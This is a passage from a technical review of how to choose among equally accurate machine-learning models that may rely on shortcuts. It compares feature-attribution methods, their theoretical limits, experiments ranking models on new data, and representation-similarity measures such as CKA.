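1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Cluster them by similarity. The method used, spectral clustering, also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues.
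4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated clusters, and show those clusters to a person.

SpRAy grouped the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs into four clusters. The heatmaps were brightest on a horse and rider in one cluster and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, they were brightest on the source tag, with one cluster for portrait photographs and one for landscape.

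SpRAy also found a shortcut in how the network recognised aeroplanes. The software had made aeroplane photographs square by padding their borders, mostly with plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use the padding. People who inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye had missed this. A developer who chose the network because its horse heatmaps looked sensible would still have chosen a model that used a shortcut for aeroplanes.

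### Different explainers, different answers

The result of comparing attributions also depends on the explanation method. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about the same model. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and there was no established way to resolve them.

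*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a neural network predicts that one patient has diabetes. Plain gradients rank a score for family history as the most important feature. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give glucose a large positive attribution, but body mass index counts against diabetes in SHAP and in favour of it in the other two.

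The methods can give different results and all be correct, because they measure different things. For example, a model with one input might output that input up to 1, and 1 for anything larger. At an input of 3, the gradient is 0, because a small change to the input doesn't affect the output. Integrated gradients gives 1 if the baseline is 0, and 0 if the baseline is 2. A developer comparing two models must therefore use the same method and settings for both.

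### Comparing different kinds of model

Comparing models by the input features they rely on is difficult when the models belong to different families. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets with three seeds each, for a total of 360 models. Four kinds were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests), and the fifth was logistic regression, which is linear. For each dataset and seed, Thackshanaramana calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP values of each pair of models, using only the test inputs on which all five models gave the same answer.

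Over 93,510 comparisons, the correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression, a difference of about 0.92 standard deviations. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one. On census data, XGBoost based its income predictions mainly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. A fairness reviewer would probably question only the logistic regression model, although both models made the same predictions for the people compared.

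A further experiment added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Some of the disagreement between model families reflects a real difference in strategy. If an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can learn that each matters more when the other is high. A linear model can't learn this interaction, so its attribution for education is the same whatever the person's experience.

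But part of the gap may come from the algorithms used to calculate SHAP values rather than from the models, because the study used one algorithm for the trees and a different one for logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, which works the same way for every model, the gap was only 0.078.

The models also differed more than a reader would expect from the title. Logistic regression averaged 79.2% accuracy, and the tree-based models averaged between 81.8% and 82.7%. On average, all five gave the same answer on only 68.3% of test inputs, so a developer could have seen without any explanations that they behaved differently.

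Thackshanaramana presents a controlled test as the clearest evidence that the model family causes the gap. On identical training data, XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with each other and 0.369 with logistic regression. However, XGBoost uses no random sampling by default, so changing the seed would have produced the same model. Neural networks give more informative evidence about retraining, and two of them agreed hardly more with each other than with a model from another family.

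### Comparing retrained copies

Ley and colleagues studied this instability by training 1,000 networks on financial data, such as loan records, with only the random starting weights differing between them. Explanations for the same person were often inconsistent across networks that performed about equally well. Combining several networks into an ensemble or averaging over slightly altered copies of each network made the explanations more consistent.

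Ensembles can give loan applicants more consistent explanations, but they don't help choose a strategy. Averaging the $x_1$ and $x_2$ models produces the model in the last row of the earlier table, and that model still relies on the shortcut.

Selecting a strategy would be easier if the retrained models fell into a few distinct groups. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) tested whether they do by retraining a model hundreds of times, averaging each copy's SHAP values over inputs near the decision boundary, and clustering the results. In a February 2026 version, 200 networks trained to predict income from census data formed two clusters in each of five splits, with an average accuracy of about 85% throughout. Networks trained on breast cancer measurements formed a single cluster. The two income clusters were not far apart, since the lowest cosine similarity was 0.90, where 1 means that two sets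 of SHAP values are proportional.

A revised version from October 2026 no longer claims any particular number of groups. In it, Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, one for each combination of 100 splits of the data and 100 strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy averaged 98.4% and hardly varied. The most important genes changed gradually as the penalty became weaker, and the top 50 genes under the strongest and weakest penalties had only about 34 in common.

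The number of clusters depended on the explainer, even though the models were the same. With LIME, the method found two clusters in all 100 splits. With SHAP, it found two in 19 splits, three in 56 and four or more in the other 25. This is also a reason to be cautious with SpRAy, because a clustering algorithm can divide a gradual change into groups that look like separate strategies.

Models at the two ends of the range may still differ in how well they would work at new sites. Bensmail took the twelve genes most specific to each end and compared tumours with normal tissue at 30 of the sites that had supplied samples. Of the genes specific to strongly regularised models, ten differed in the same direction at most sites. Only five of the other twelve did, and several of the rest differed in opposite directions in different tissues. This suggests that the strongly regularised models would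 transfer better, but the comparison did not measure the models' accuracy at new sites. On the ordinary test data, the strongly regularised models were 0.21 percentage points more accurate on average and did better in 96 of the 100 splits.

Bensmail also simulated 50 analyses, each of which averaged attributions over 100 models. The resulting gene list usually mixed genes from both ends of the range, and in 43 analyses it covered the two sets together better than any of the 100 models did. A developer who summarises a group of candidates this way may therefore judge a strategy that none of them uses.

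### Checking explanations against the model

If explainers disagree, a developer needs to know which explanation to trust. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, while *plausibility* is the degree to which it matches what people think the reasons should be. Researchers often score explanations against a fixed "correct" answer, such as an expert's mask. Rawal and colleagues argue that this hides the differences between models, because it rewards an explainer for giving the same explanation for every model. A heatmap centred on the horse would score highly even as an explanation of the Fisher-vector classifier, which relied on the tag. An expert's mask is therefore suitable for judging a model's strategy only after another check has shown that the explanation is faithful.

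Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for scoring explanations:

- Under *local contextualization*, the best explanation can change from one input to another.
- Under *model relativism*, it should change when a different model makes similar predictions by a different mechanism.
- Under *on-manifold evaluation*, the score should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic inputs, and not on artificial ones that an explainer creates.

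Their own method, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its highest-ranked features predict the model's output. For each input, AXE finds the most similar inputs in the dataset, comparing only the top few features. It then uses the model's outputs on those neighbours to predict the model's output on the original input. The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is right. Because AXE predicts the model's output and not the true label, an explanation can score well even when the model is wrong.

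Someone can manipulate a model's explanations without changing its predictions. On ten models altered in this way, AXE always gave its highest score to the explanation that named the feature the model really used. On one model built to rely on race, the correct explanation scored 0.99 and a false one scored 0.74. Of two common scores based on changing the input and measuring the effect, one was wrong on three of the ten models and the other on seven.

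AXE can't identify a shortcut that always matches the intended feature. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal throughout the dataset, an input has the same neighbours on either feature, so an explanation that names $x_2$ gets a perfect score for the model that uses only $x_1$. The third principle guarantees this result, because that model and the one that uses only $x_2$ behave identically on all realistic inputs. But the second principle requires their explanations to differ.

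### The limits that theorems set

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that some popular methods can fail even when calculated exactly. The theorems apply to methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, and whose attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the models' separate attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

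A developer might use such a method to decide whether a small change to a feature would affect a flexible model, such as a neural network. In the worst case, the decision is no better than a guess, because a rule based on the attributions flags unaffected models at least as often as affected ones.

A one-feature example shows how this can happen. The first model's output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays level. The second model's output stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.9, then rises to 1 as the input reaches 1. At an input of 1, with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives an attribution of 1 for both models. But lowering the input to 0.95 doesn't change the first model's output and halves the second's.

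The theorems cover the worst case over a large class of models, so they don't show that attributions are uninformative about the networks that training usually produces. They also don't apply to simple classes such as linear models, whose weights fully determine how their output responds to a change in the input, or to plain gradients, which don't add up in the way the theorems require. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that a developer with a specific question can often answer it better by changing the input and running the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. Attributions averaged over many inputs might still predict which of several trained models will do best on new data, but only experiments can show whether they do.

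## How well feature attributions rank models on new data

To test whether attributions can help choose between models, researchers rank several models by their attributions and compare that ranking with the models' known accuracy on new data. Attributions rank models best when someone knows the shortcut in advance and the models differ mainly in how much they rely on it. Even then, they have ranked models only slightly better than accuracy on ten labelled examples from the new source.

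### A simulated user who knows the shortcut

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they introduced LIME. Models had to classify 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added ten artificial features to act as shortcuts. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so its presence doubled the odds of the second class. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and did not help predict the class.

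They then trained random forests until they had pairs whose validation accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. The validation set had only 320 reviews, so the two forests in a pair must have got exactly the same number right. For each pair, a program played the part of a user:

1. It looks at the LIME explanations for a few validation reviews.
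2. It marks every artificial feature in those explanations as untrustworthy.
3. It removes the marked features from LIME's equation for each validation review. If the equation's answer changes, the prediction counts as untrustworthy.
4. It chooses the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions.

Across 800 runs, LIME led to the choice of the better random forest more often than a greedy method that removes the most influential words one at a time. A gradient-based method did only slightly better than chance. LIME worked best when the program picked reviews whose explanations covered many important features without repeating them, especially when it used only a few reviews.

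*Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with CLE, a variant of LIME that also weights pairs of words, such as "not" and "bad". CLE approximated models more closely than LIME did. For one classifier of book reviews, its average error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0257 for LIME. Yet using CLE led to the better forest only about as often as using LIME did.

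These tests show that attributions can contain the information needed to choose between two models. But the simulated user recognises all ten shortcuts on sight. A developer who could do that would not need explanations. They could delete the ten features from the validation reviews and measure accuracy again to see which forest depended on them.

### Scoring explanations against an expert's mask

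A developer who can't list the shortcuts may still know which part of an image ought to matter. Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, combined this knowledge with accuracy in one score:

$$\text{score}(f) = \alpha \cdot \text{accuracy}(f) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{explanation quality}(f)$$

The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where only explanation quality counts, to 1, where only accuracy counts. Jia and colleagues measured explanation quality by comparing each attribution map with a mask drawn by an expert. They calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random pixel inside the mask has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. Random attributions would score 0.5.

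They first checked whether more accurate networks had better explanations. They trained seven networks on photographs of 200 bird species and on 534 photographs with or without kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. Depending on the explanation method, the correlation between accuracy and explanation quality was 0.52 to 0.75 for the birds and 0.67 to 0.79 for the trees. All eight correlations were positive, but only one exceeded 0.754, the threshold for significance at the 5% level with only seven networks. The explanations for the trees were poor, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.63.

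For the selection test, Jia and colleagues used 20% of the tree photographs for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing. They trained each network for 50 passes through the training data, saved a copy after each pass, and chose the copy with the highest validation score. The table gives the chosen copy's test accuracy, averaged over ten random splits. Of the weights they tried, 0.8 had the highest average across the seven networks.

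| Network | Accuracy only (α = 1) | Combined (α = 0.8) | Explanations only (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| DenseNet | 82.4% | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 82.2% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.7% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.4% | 83.5% | 82.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 82.0% | 81.5% | 77.3% |
| VGG-11 | 84.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% |

The combined score improved accuracy by an average of 0.27 points, or one photograph out of the 374 in the test set. Even if a developer could pick the best $\alpha$ for each network after seeing the test results, the largest gain would be 0.88 points. Choosing by explanations alone lowered accuracy by about 1.9 points on average.

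Jia and colleagues also found that masks for about five photographs, a tenth of the validation images, helped AlexNet at least as much as masks for all of the validation images. They interpret this as evidence that a few masks are enough, but much of the difference between settings could also be noise.

The main limitation is that the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the results don't show that a network whose attributions fall on the tree will do better in another region or with another camera. An accuracy of 82% measured on 53 validation images has a standard error of about 5 points, so any extra clue can help someone with so little validation data choose among 50 copies.

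More validation data would reduce this noise but not remove it when models are nearly equal. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no rule can use validation data to rank such models in a way that is faithful, stable and complete, all three together. It proves the same about ranking features by importance when the features are strongly correlated, so switching from accuracy to attributions doesn't avoid the problem. A ranking that lacks one of these properties can still be useful.

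### Ten examples from the new source

In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of using ten examples from a new dataset to predict which of two models would be more accurate on the whole dataset. The simpler way is to label the ten examples and count how many each model gets right. The other is to use each model's attributions to calculate a number they call a *factor*, which should be higher the more the model relies on a particular shortcut.

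One of the datasets was PAWS, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Many of its pairs use the same words in a different order, such as a question about good people becoming bad and one about bad people becoming good. A model that only compares words will treat these pairs as paraphrases. The factor for PAWS is the average attribution on the swapped words, which are "good" and "bad" in this example.

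They designed other factors for HANS, the test of entailment shortcuts on which the 100 BERT runs differed widely. For pairs in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, the factor compares the attributions on the shared words in the two sentences. For pairs in which the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, the factor is the attribution on words such as "unless". For example, "Unless the doctors ran, the lawyers encouraged the scientists" does not entail that the doctors ran, and a model has to use the word "unless" to classify the pair correctly.

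The score for model $i$ is the average of the factor $f$ over the ten examples:

$$F(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} f\big(x_j, \varphi_i(x_j)\big)$$

Here $\varphi_i(x_j)$ stands for the attributions of model $i$ on example $x_j$. Singhal and colleagues predicted that the model with the higher score would be less accurate. They repeated this for 400 to 500 random draws of ten examples and counted how often they ranked each pair of models correctly.

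They used *inoculation*, adding small amounts of data from the new source to the training data, to get models that differed. Their versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, ranged from 35.0% to 90.8% accuracy on PAWS and from 66.8% to 99.8% on the first kind of HANS pair. They also used MSGS, an artificial dataset in which a grammatical feature, such as an adjective, always appears with the word "the" in the positive training examples. Both features predict the label in training, but only the grammatical one does in the new data.

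The table gives the share of model pairs that each method ranked correctly, using the factor designed for each test.

| Test | Accuracy on ten examples | Factor with SHAP | Factor with LIME | Factor with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% | 98.2% | 85.6% |
| HANS, unbroken stretch | 90.6% | 91.3% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| HANS, grammatical unit | 81.6% | 87.1% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
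| MSGS, irregular verbs | 90.9% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| MSGS, -ing verbs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| MSGS, adjectives | 89.9% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 87.4% |

Averaged over the six tests, accuracy on ten examples ranked 89% of pairs correctly. The factors ranked 91% correctly with SHAP or LIME and 87% with integrated gradients. For PAWS and HANS, Singhal and colleagues put SHAP in their main results because it worked best there. A developer who had chosen LIME beforehand would have ranked models much better than by using accuracy on PAWS, but worse on both parts of HANS.

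The factor also has to match the shortcut. On PAWS, the general-purpose factors, which were not designed for that dataset, ranked only 57% to 74% of model pairs correctly with SHAP. Ranking the more confident model higher did much worse and was right only 9.2% of the time.

Factors helped most with models that were close in accuracy. Two of the MSGS models had 95% and 98% accuracy on the new data. The factor always ranked them correctly, while accuracy on ten labeled examples did so only 58% of the time. If the two models make errors independently, they will tie on ten examples about 54% of the time. However, the worse model is only 3 points less accurate, so a developer who relied on those examples would lose about 1.3 points of accuracy on average. In the share of pairs ranked correctly, this mistake counts as much as choosing a model with 35% accuracy over one with 91%.

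A factor doesn't need labels, which could help when labels are expensive. But someone still has to know the shortcut and find the relevant words, and a person who can mark the swapped words in ten pairs of sentences can usually also label whether the sentences in each pair mean the same thing.

Inoculated models are also an easy case. They are copies of one network with different amounts of training against the shortcut, so they differ mainly in how much they rely on it, which is what the factor measures. Copies trained with different seeds may differ in several ways. Singhal and colleagues did not try their method on such copies, although the 100 BERT runs would have been a natural test. A developer with enough labelled data from the new source to inoculate a model can also use some of it to test the candidates directly.

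### Why factors fail across architectures

Singhal and colleagues also compared RoBERTa with two other pretrained language models, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. Over HANS and PAWS together, accuracy on ten examples ranked only 61% of pairs correctly, while the best attribution factor reached 83%. However, each test had only three pairs, and the results for individual pairs cast doubt on this advantage.

The table covers four pairs of models on PAWS, with the less accurate model first in each pair. One factor is the difference in total attribution between the two sentences, and the other is the difference in attribution on the words they share.

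| Pair, with accuracy on PAWS | Accuracy on ten examples | Total attribution | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa 69.7%, ELECTRA 80.5% | 77.4% | 99.8% | 0% |
| RoBERTa 69.7%, DeBERTa 71.8% | 54.6% | 100% | 0% |
| ELECTRA 80.5%, RoBERTa 82.9% | 55.2% | 0% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa 71.8%, RoBERTa 82.9% | 67.2% | 0% | 99.6% |

The total-attribution factor almost always ranks RoBERTa below the other model, even when RoBERTa is the better of the two, while the shared-words factor almost always ranks it above. Both factors reflect the kind of network, so whether they rank a pair correctly depends on which RoBERTa model is in it.

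Each pretrained network has its own typical way of spreading attribution over a sentence, and the differences between networks can be much larger than the variation between examples. Suppose a factor averages 0.3 for one model and 0.1 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between examples. If the two vary independently, the difference between their averages over ten examples has a standard error of about 0.045. The gap of 0.2 is more than four times as large, so practically any ten examples will give the same ranking, which can make the method look reliable even when the ranking is wrong.

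Thackshanaramana argues from the differences between tree-based and linear models that choosing a model also means choosing which features will serve as the reasons for its predictions. Developers should therefore be wary of comparing attributions between architectures, whereas accuracy, though noisy when measured on ten labelled examples, means the same thing for every model.

### Plausible explanations that are also faithful

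In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) tested whether plausible explanations are a better guide when they are also faithful. They used models that answer questions about images, and annotations that mark which objects matter for each question. They measured plausibility by the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the annotations. They measured faithfulness by how much the model's confidence changed when they kept only the parts of the image with the highest attributions, and when they removed those parts.

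Across 4 million predictions, plausible explanations were associated with correct answers only when they were also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation was as plausible as possible, and about 12.5% when it was as implausible as possible. Among the least faithful, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

This pattern does not hold for comparisons between models. The correlation between a model's average plausibility and its accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. In one comparison, models trained in the ordinary way had an average plausibility score of 28.8 and 36.8% accuracy on the new data, while models trained with the VISFIS method scored 22.7 for plausibility and reached 43.8% accuracy. A developer who chose the more plausible model would have lost 7 percentage points of accuracy.

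Faithfulness partly explains why plausibility works differently for judging individual predictions than for judging whole models. In models with low average plausibility, about half of the least plausible explanations were also among the least faithful, so they were weak evidence of a wrong answer. In models with middling plausibility, only 2% of the least plausible explanations were also among the least faithful. A model's average plausibility therefore includes both explanations that help identify mistakes and explanations that are uninformative.

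Ying and colleagues then asked whether measurements on ID data could predict a model's accuracy on OOD data. They used three measures of being "right for the right reasons": accuracy when only the important objects are visible, stability when unimportant objects change, and uncertainty when only unimportant objects are visible. They fitted a formula to 90 models at a time and tested it on ten others.

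| Measurements on ID data | Correlation with OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.863 |
| Accuracy and the three measures | 0.852 |
| Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness | 0.861 |
| Accuracy and average confidence | 0.907 |
| Accuracy with only the important objects visible | 0.333 |

Adding the three measures made the prediction slightly worse, probably because the formula fitted chance patterns in the 90 models. Adding them helped slightly in one of three further combinations of model and dataset and hurt in the other two.

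Two features of the experiment limit what this result shows. First, the models differed in ID accuracy, which gave ID accuracy an advantage it would not have among equally accurate models. Second, Ying and colleagues created the new data by changing how often different kinds of question appeared, while the three measures concern parts of the image. A model can use the right objects and still rely too heavily on the wording of the question.

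*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found a similar gap between artificial and real data. In the artificial images, the network had to count crosses, but a shape in one corner indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. Networks whose attributions overlapped more with the crosses did much better. On medical images in which disease was linked to the hospital or the angle of the image, how well attributions matched the expert's mask was not strongly related to accuracy on new data, possibly because a shortcut such as overall contrast affects the whole image, including the part inside the mask.

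Even the results on the artificial images included an exception. Viviano and colleagues trained one group of networks on images with everything outside the crosses scrambled, so these networks could not learn the corner shape. They did well on the test, but their attribution maps still highlighted the shape, so a developer who rejected them for that reason would have rejected good models.

Checking faithfulness first is sensible, but it is harder on new data, where faithfulness scores can rise without the explanations becoming more faithful. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) measured how much a model's confidence fell when they hid the words with the highest attributions. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, an attribution method called DeepLift scored 0.16 on other Yelp reviews and 0.23 on IMDB film reviews. Hiding randomly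 chosen words scored 0.12 and 0.19, so DeepLift's advantage over chance was 0.04 in both cases. Anyone calculating attributions on data from a new source should therefore compare them with random ones.

### X-rays from new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran a large test with a real change of source. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both there, at another American hospital (Stanford) and on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, for a total of 303,768 decisions per network. For each decision, they calculated how concentrated the attribution was on the chest:

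$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether $E$ could separate correct findings from false alarms. For DenseNet, the AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.48 at the training hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three, with 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. When they added $E$ to an error detector that already used confidence, the results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. Attributions on the chest were a poor guide because patterns inside the chest also cause confident false alarms.

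In Hanoi, adding $E$ made DenseNet's error detector worse by 0.023. Once confidence was taken into account, DenseNet's findings at the training hospital were slightly more likely to be wrong when the attribution was more concentrated on the chest, whereas in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which diseases the network reported at each site. Because the relationship between sensible-looking attributions and correct answers can change direction at a new site, a selection rule checked only on ID data may not work there.

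This study tested whether attributions reveal individual errors, and two networks are too few to test a ranking. DenseNet had more of its attribution on the chest and was slightly more accurate at all the sites, so choosing by attributions would have picked the more accurate network. But DenseNet was also more accurate at the training hospital, so ordinary testing would have led to the same choice.

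### Current language models

Singhal and colleagues tested language models that are tiny by current standards and only had to choose between two answers. No published test seems to have checked whether attributions can rank today's large language models on new data. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to these models, but the main difficulties probably will. Someone still has to know what the shortcut looks like, and developers often choose between models from different companies, whose attributions may not be comparable.

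More recent work often looks at models' written reasons instead. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) examines models that judge other models' answers, and compares their written reasons with those of people. More accurate judges mostly gave reasons closer to the human ones. The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were nearly equal in accuracy but still differed clearly in the quality of their reasons. A smaller model, o3-mini, had competitive accuracy, but its reasons matched the human ones far less well.

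Written reasons can therefore distinguish between equally accurate models, but that doesn't show which model will do better on new data. Even on familiar tasks, *T-FIX* (2025) found no consistent link across six large language models between accuracy and how closely the models' written explanations followed experts' criteria, even though its test was large enough to detect a moderate correlation of 0.3. Written reasons also need the same check for faithfulness as attributions, since a model can write a sensible reason for an answer that it reached in another way.

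## Comparing internal representations and loss surfaces

Two other ways of comparing models don't require knowing the shortcut in advance. One compares the activations inside the models, and the other averages the models' weights and checks whether the averaged model still works. Both can reveal that equally accurate models work differently, but neither shows which model is better.

### How similarity scores work

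A model's *representation* of an input is the pattern of internal activations the input produces. To compare two models, a developer runs both on the same inputs and records the activations of one layer in each. This gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A similarity measure turns the two tables into a single number. The inputs don't need labels, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

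Comparing the tables column by column would not work, because two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare the rows instead. They calculate how similar each pair of inputs is within the first model, do the same within the second, and check whether the two sets of similarities match. Their measure, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), is

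$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

after subtracting each neuron's average from its column. The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means that the representations are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

*Orthogonal Procrustes distance* rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible, then adds up the squared differences that remain:

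$$d(X,Y) = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term, the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, is larger when the two tables line up better after the rotation. Researchers usually scale the tables so that $\|X\|_F = \|Y\|_F = 1$, which gives the distance a range of 0 to 2.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The similarity score is the average of these correlations. A variant called PWCCA gives more weight to the pairs that account for more of the activations.

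Suppose the shape model and the colour model from the blocks example each have one neuron for outline and one for colour. The table gives their activations for four blocks.

| Block | Shape model (outline, colour) | Colour model (outline, colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Red square | −3, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Blue circle | 3, −1 | 1, −3 |
| Blue square | −3, −1 | −1, −3 |

CKA is 288/1,312, or 0.22, and the Procrustes distance is 0.8, so the models differ greatly by both measures. CCA is 1, the maximum similarity, because both models represent the same two features and CCA doesn't depend on how strongly a model represents each one.

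The old pictures correspond only to the first and last rows. On those, CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, so neither measure distinguishes the models. If the shortcut matches the intended feature less closely, ID data may still reveal a difference.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and not to those that don't (specificity).

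One test of specificity compared BERT models that differed only in their pretraining seed. A layer should be closer to the same layer in another model than to distant layers in its own. With PWCCA, one model's seventh layer was further from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did much better and could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the first model. Procrustes distance could only separate layers four or five apart.

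To test sensitivity, they gradually deleted principal components (directions in which the activations vary) from BERT's last layer, starting with those that accounted for the least variation. They measured how much useful information was left by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether a sentence is positive or negative. The probe's accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%. They counted a change as detectable once the altered layer's distance from the original was larger than the distance between models trained with different seeds.

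| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected a change. CKA depends mostly on the strongest features. Suppose a model represents colour ten times as strongly as outline, and someone deletes its outline neuron. The model can no longer tell a red circle from a red square, yet the CKA between the old and new versions is 0.99995. The Procrustes distance between them is also small, at 0.01, but it is about 200 times CKA's drop from 1.

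### Predicting accuracy on new data

Ding and colleagues then tested whether distances between representations of ID data predict differences in OOD accuracy. For each set of models, they used the following procedure:

1. Choose the model with the highest OOD accuracy as the reference.
2. Measure the distance between each model's representation and the reference's, using only ID data.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these distances and the gaps in OOD accuracy.

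They did this for one layer at a time and averaged the results. In the table, the first two rows use probe accuracy instead of OOD accuracy. The HANS row uses the 100 BERT runs. The next two rows use 100 smaller BERT models that differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and the last row uses 100 image classifiers tested on 19 kinds of corrupted image.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
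|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both seeds | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Number test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The HANS result is encouraging because the distances came from ordinary MNLI sentences, so the models' different strategies had affected how they represented familiar data.

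Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which shows how useful the distances would be for choosing between models. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of model pairs that the distances rank correctly; guessing would give 50%. On HANS, this share was 71% with PWCCA, 70% with Procrustes distance and 66% with CKA. It was 58–59% on the antonym test and 51–54% on the number test and the corrupted images. On the number test, the correlations were not statistically significant for most layers.

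Ding and colleagues suggest that the last three tests were harder because OOD accuracy varied less than on HANS, or because differences in pretraining obscured the differences caused by fine-tuning. The choice of layer also matters. On HANS, all three measures had a correlation of about 0.65 in the seventh layer, but CKA's was only 0.19 in the last layer.

### The need for a trusted reference

These results depend on knowing which model is best on new data, and a developer who knew that would deploy that model. If the reference is the best model, every other model is worse, so a larger distance can only mean a larger loss, but if the reference is an average model, a distant model could be much better or much worse.

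A similarity score can therefore help with selection only if the developer already has a reference they trust. For example, a hospital might want the replacement most like an older model that has worked well at many sites. Human judgements of which pictures look alike can also serve as a reference.

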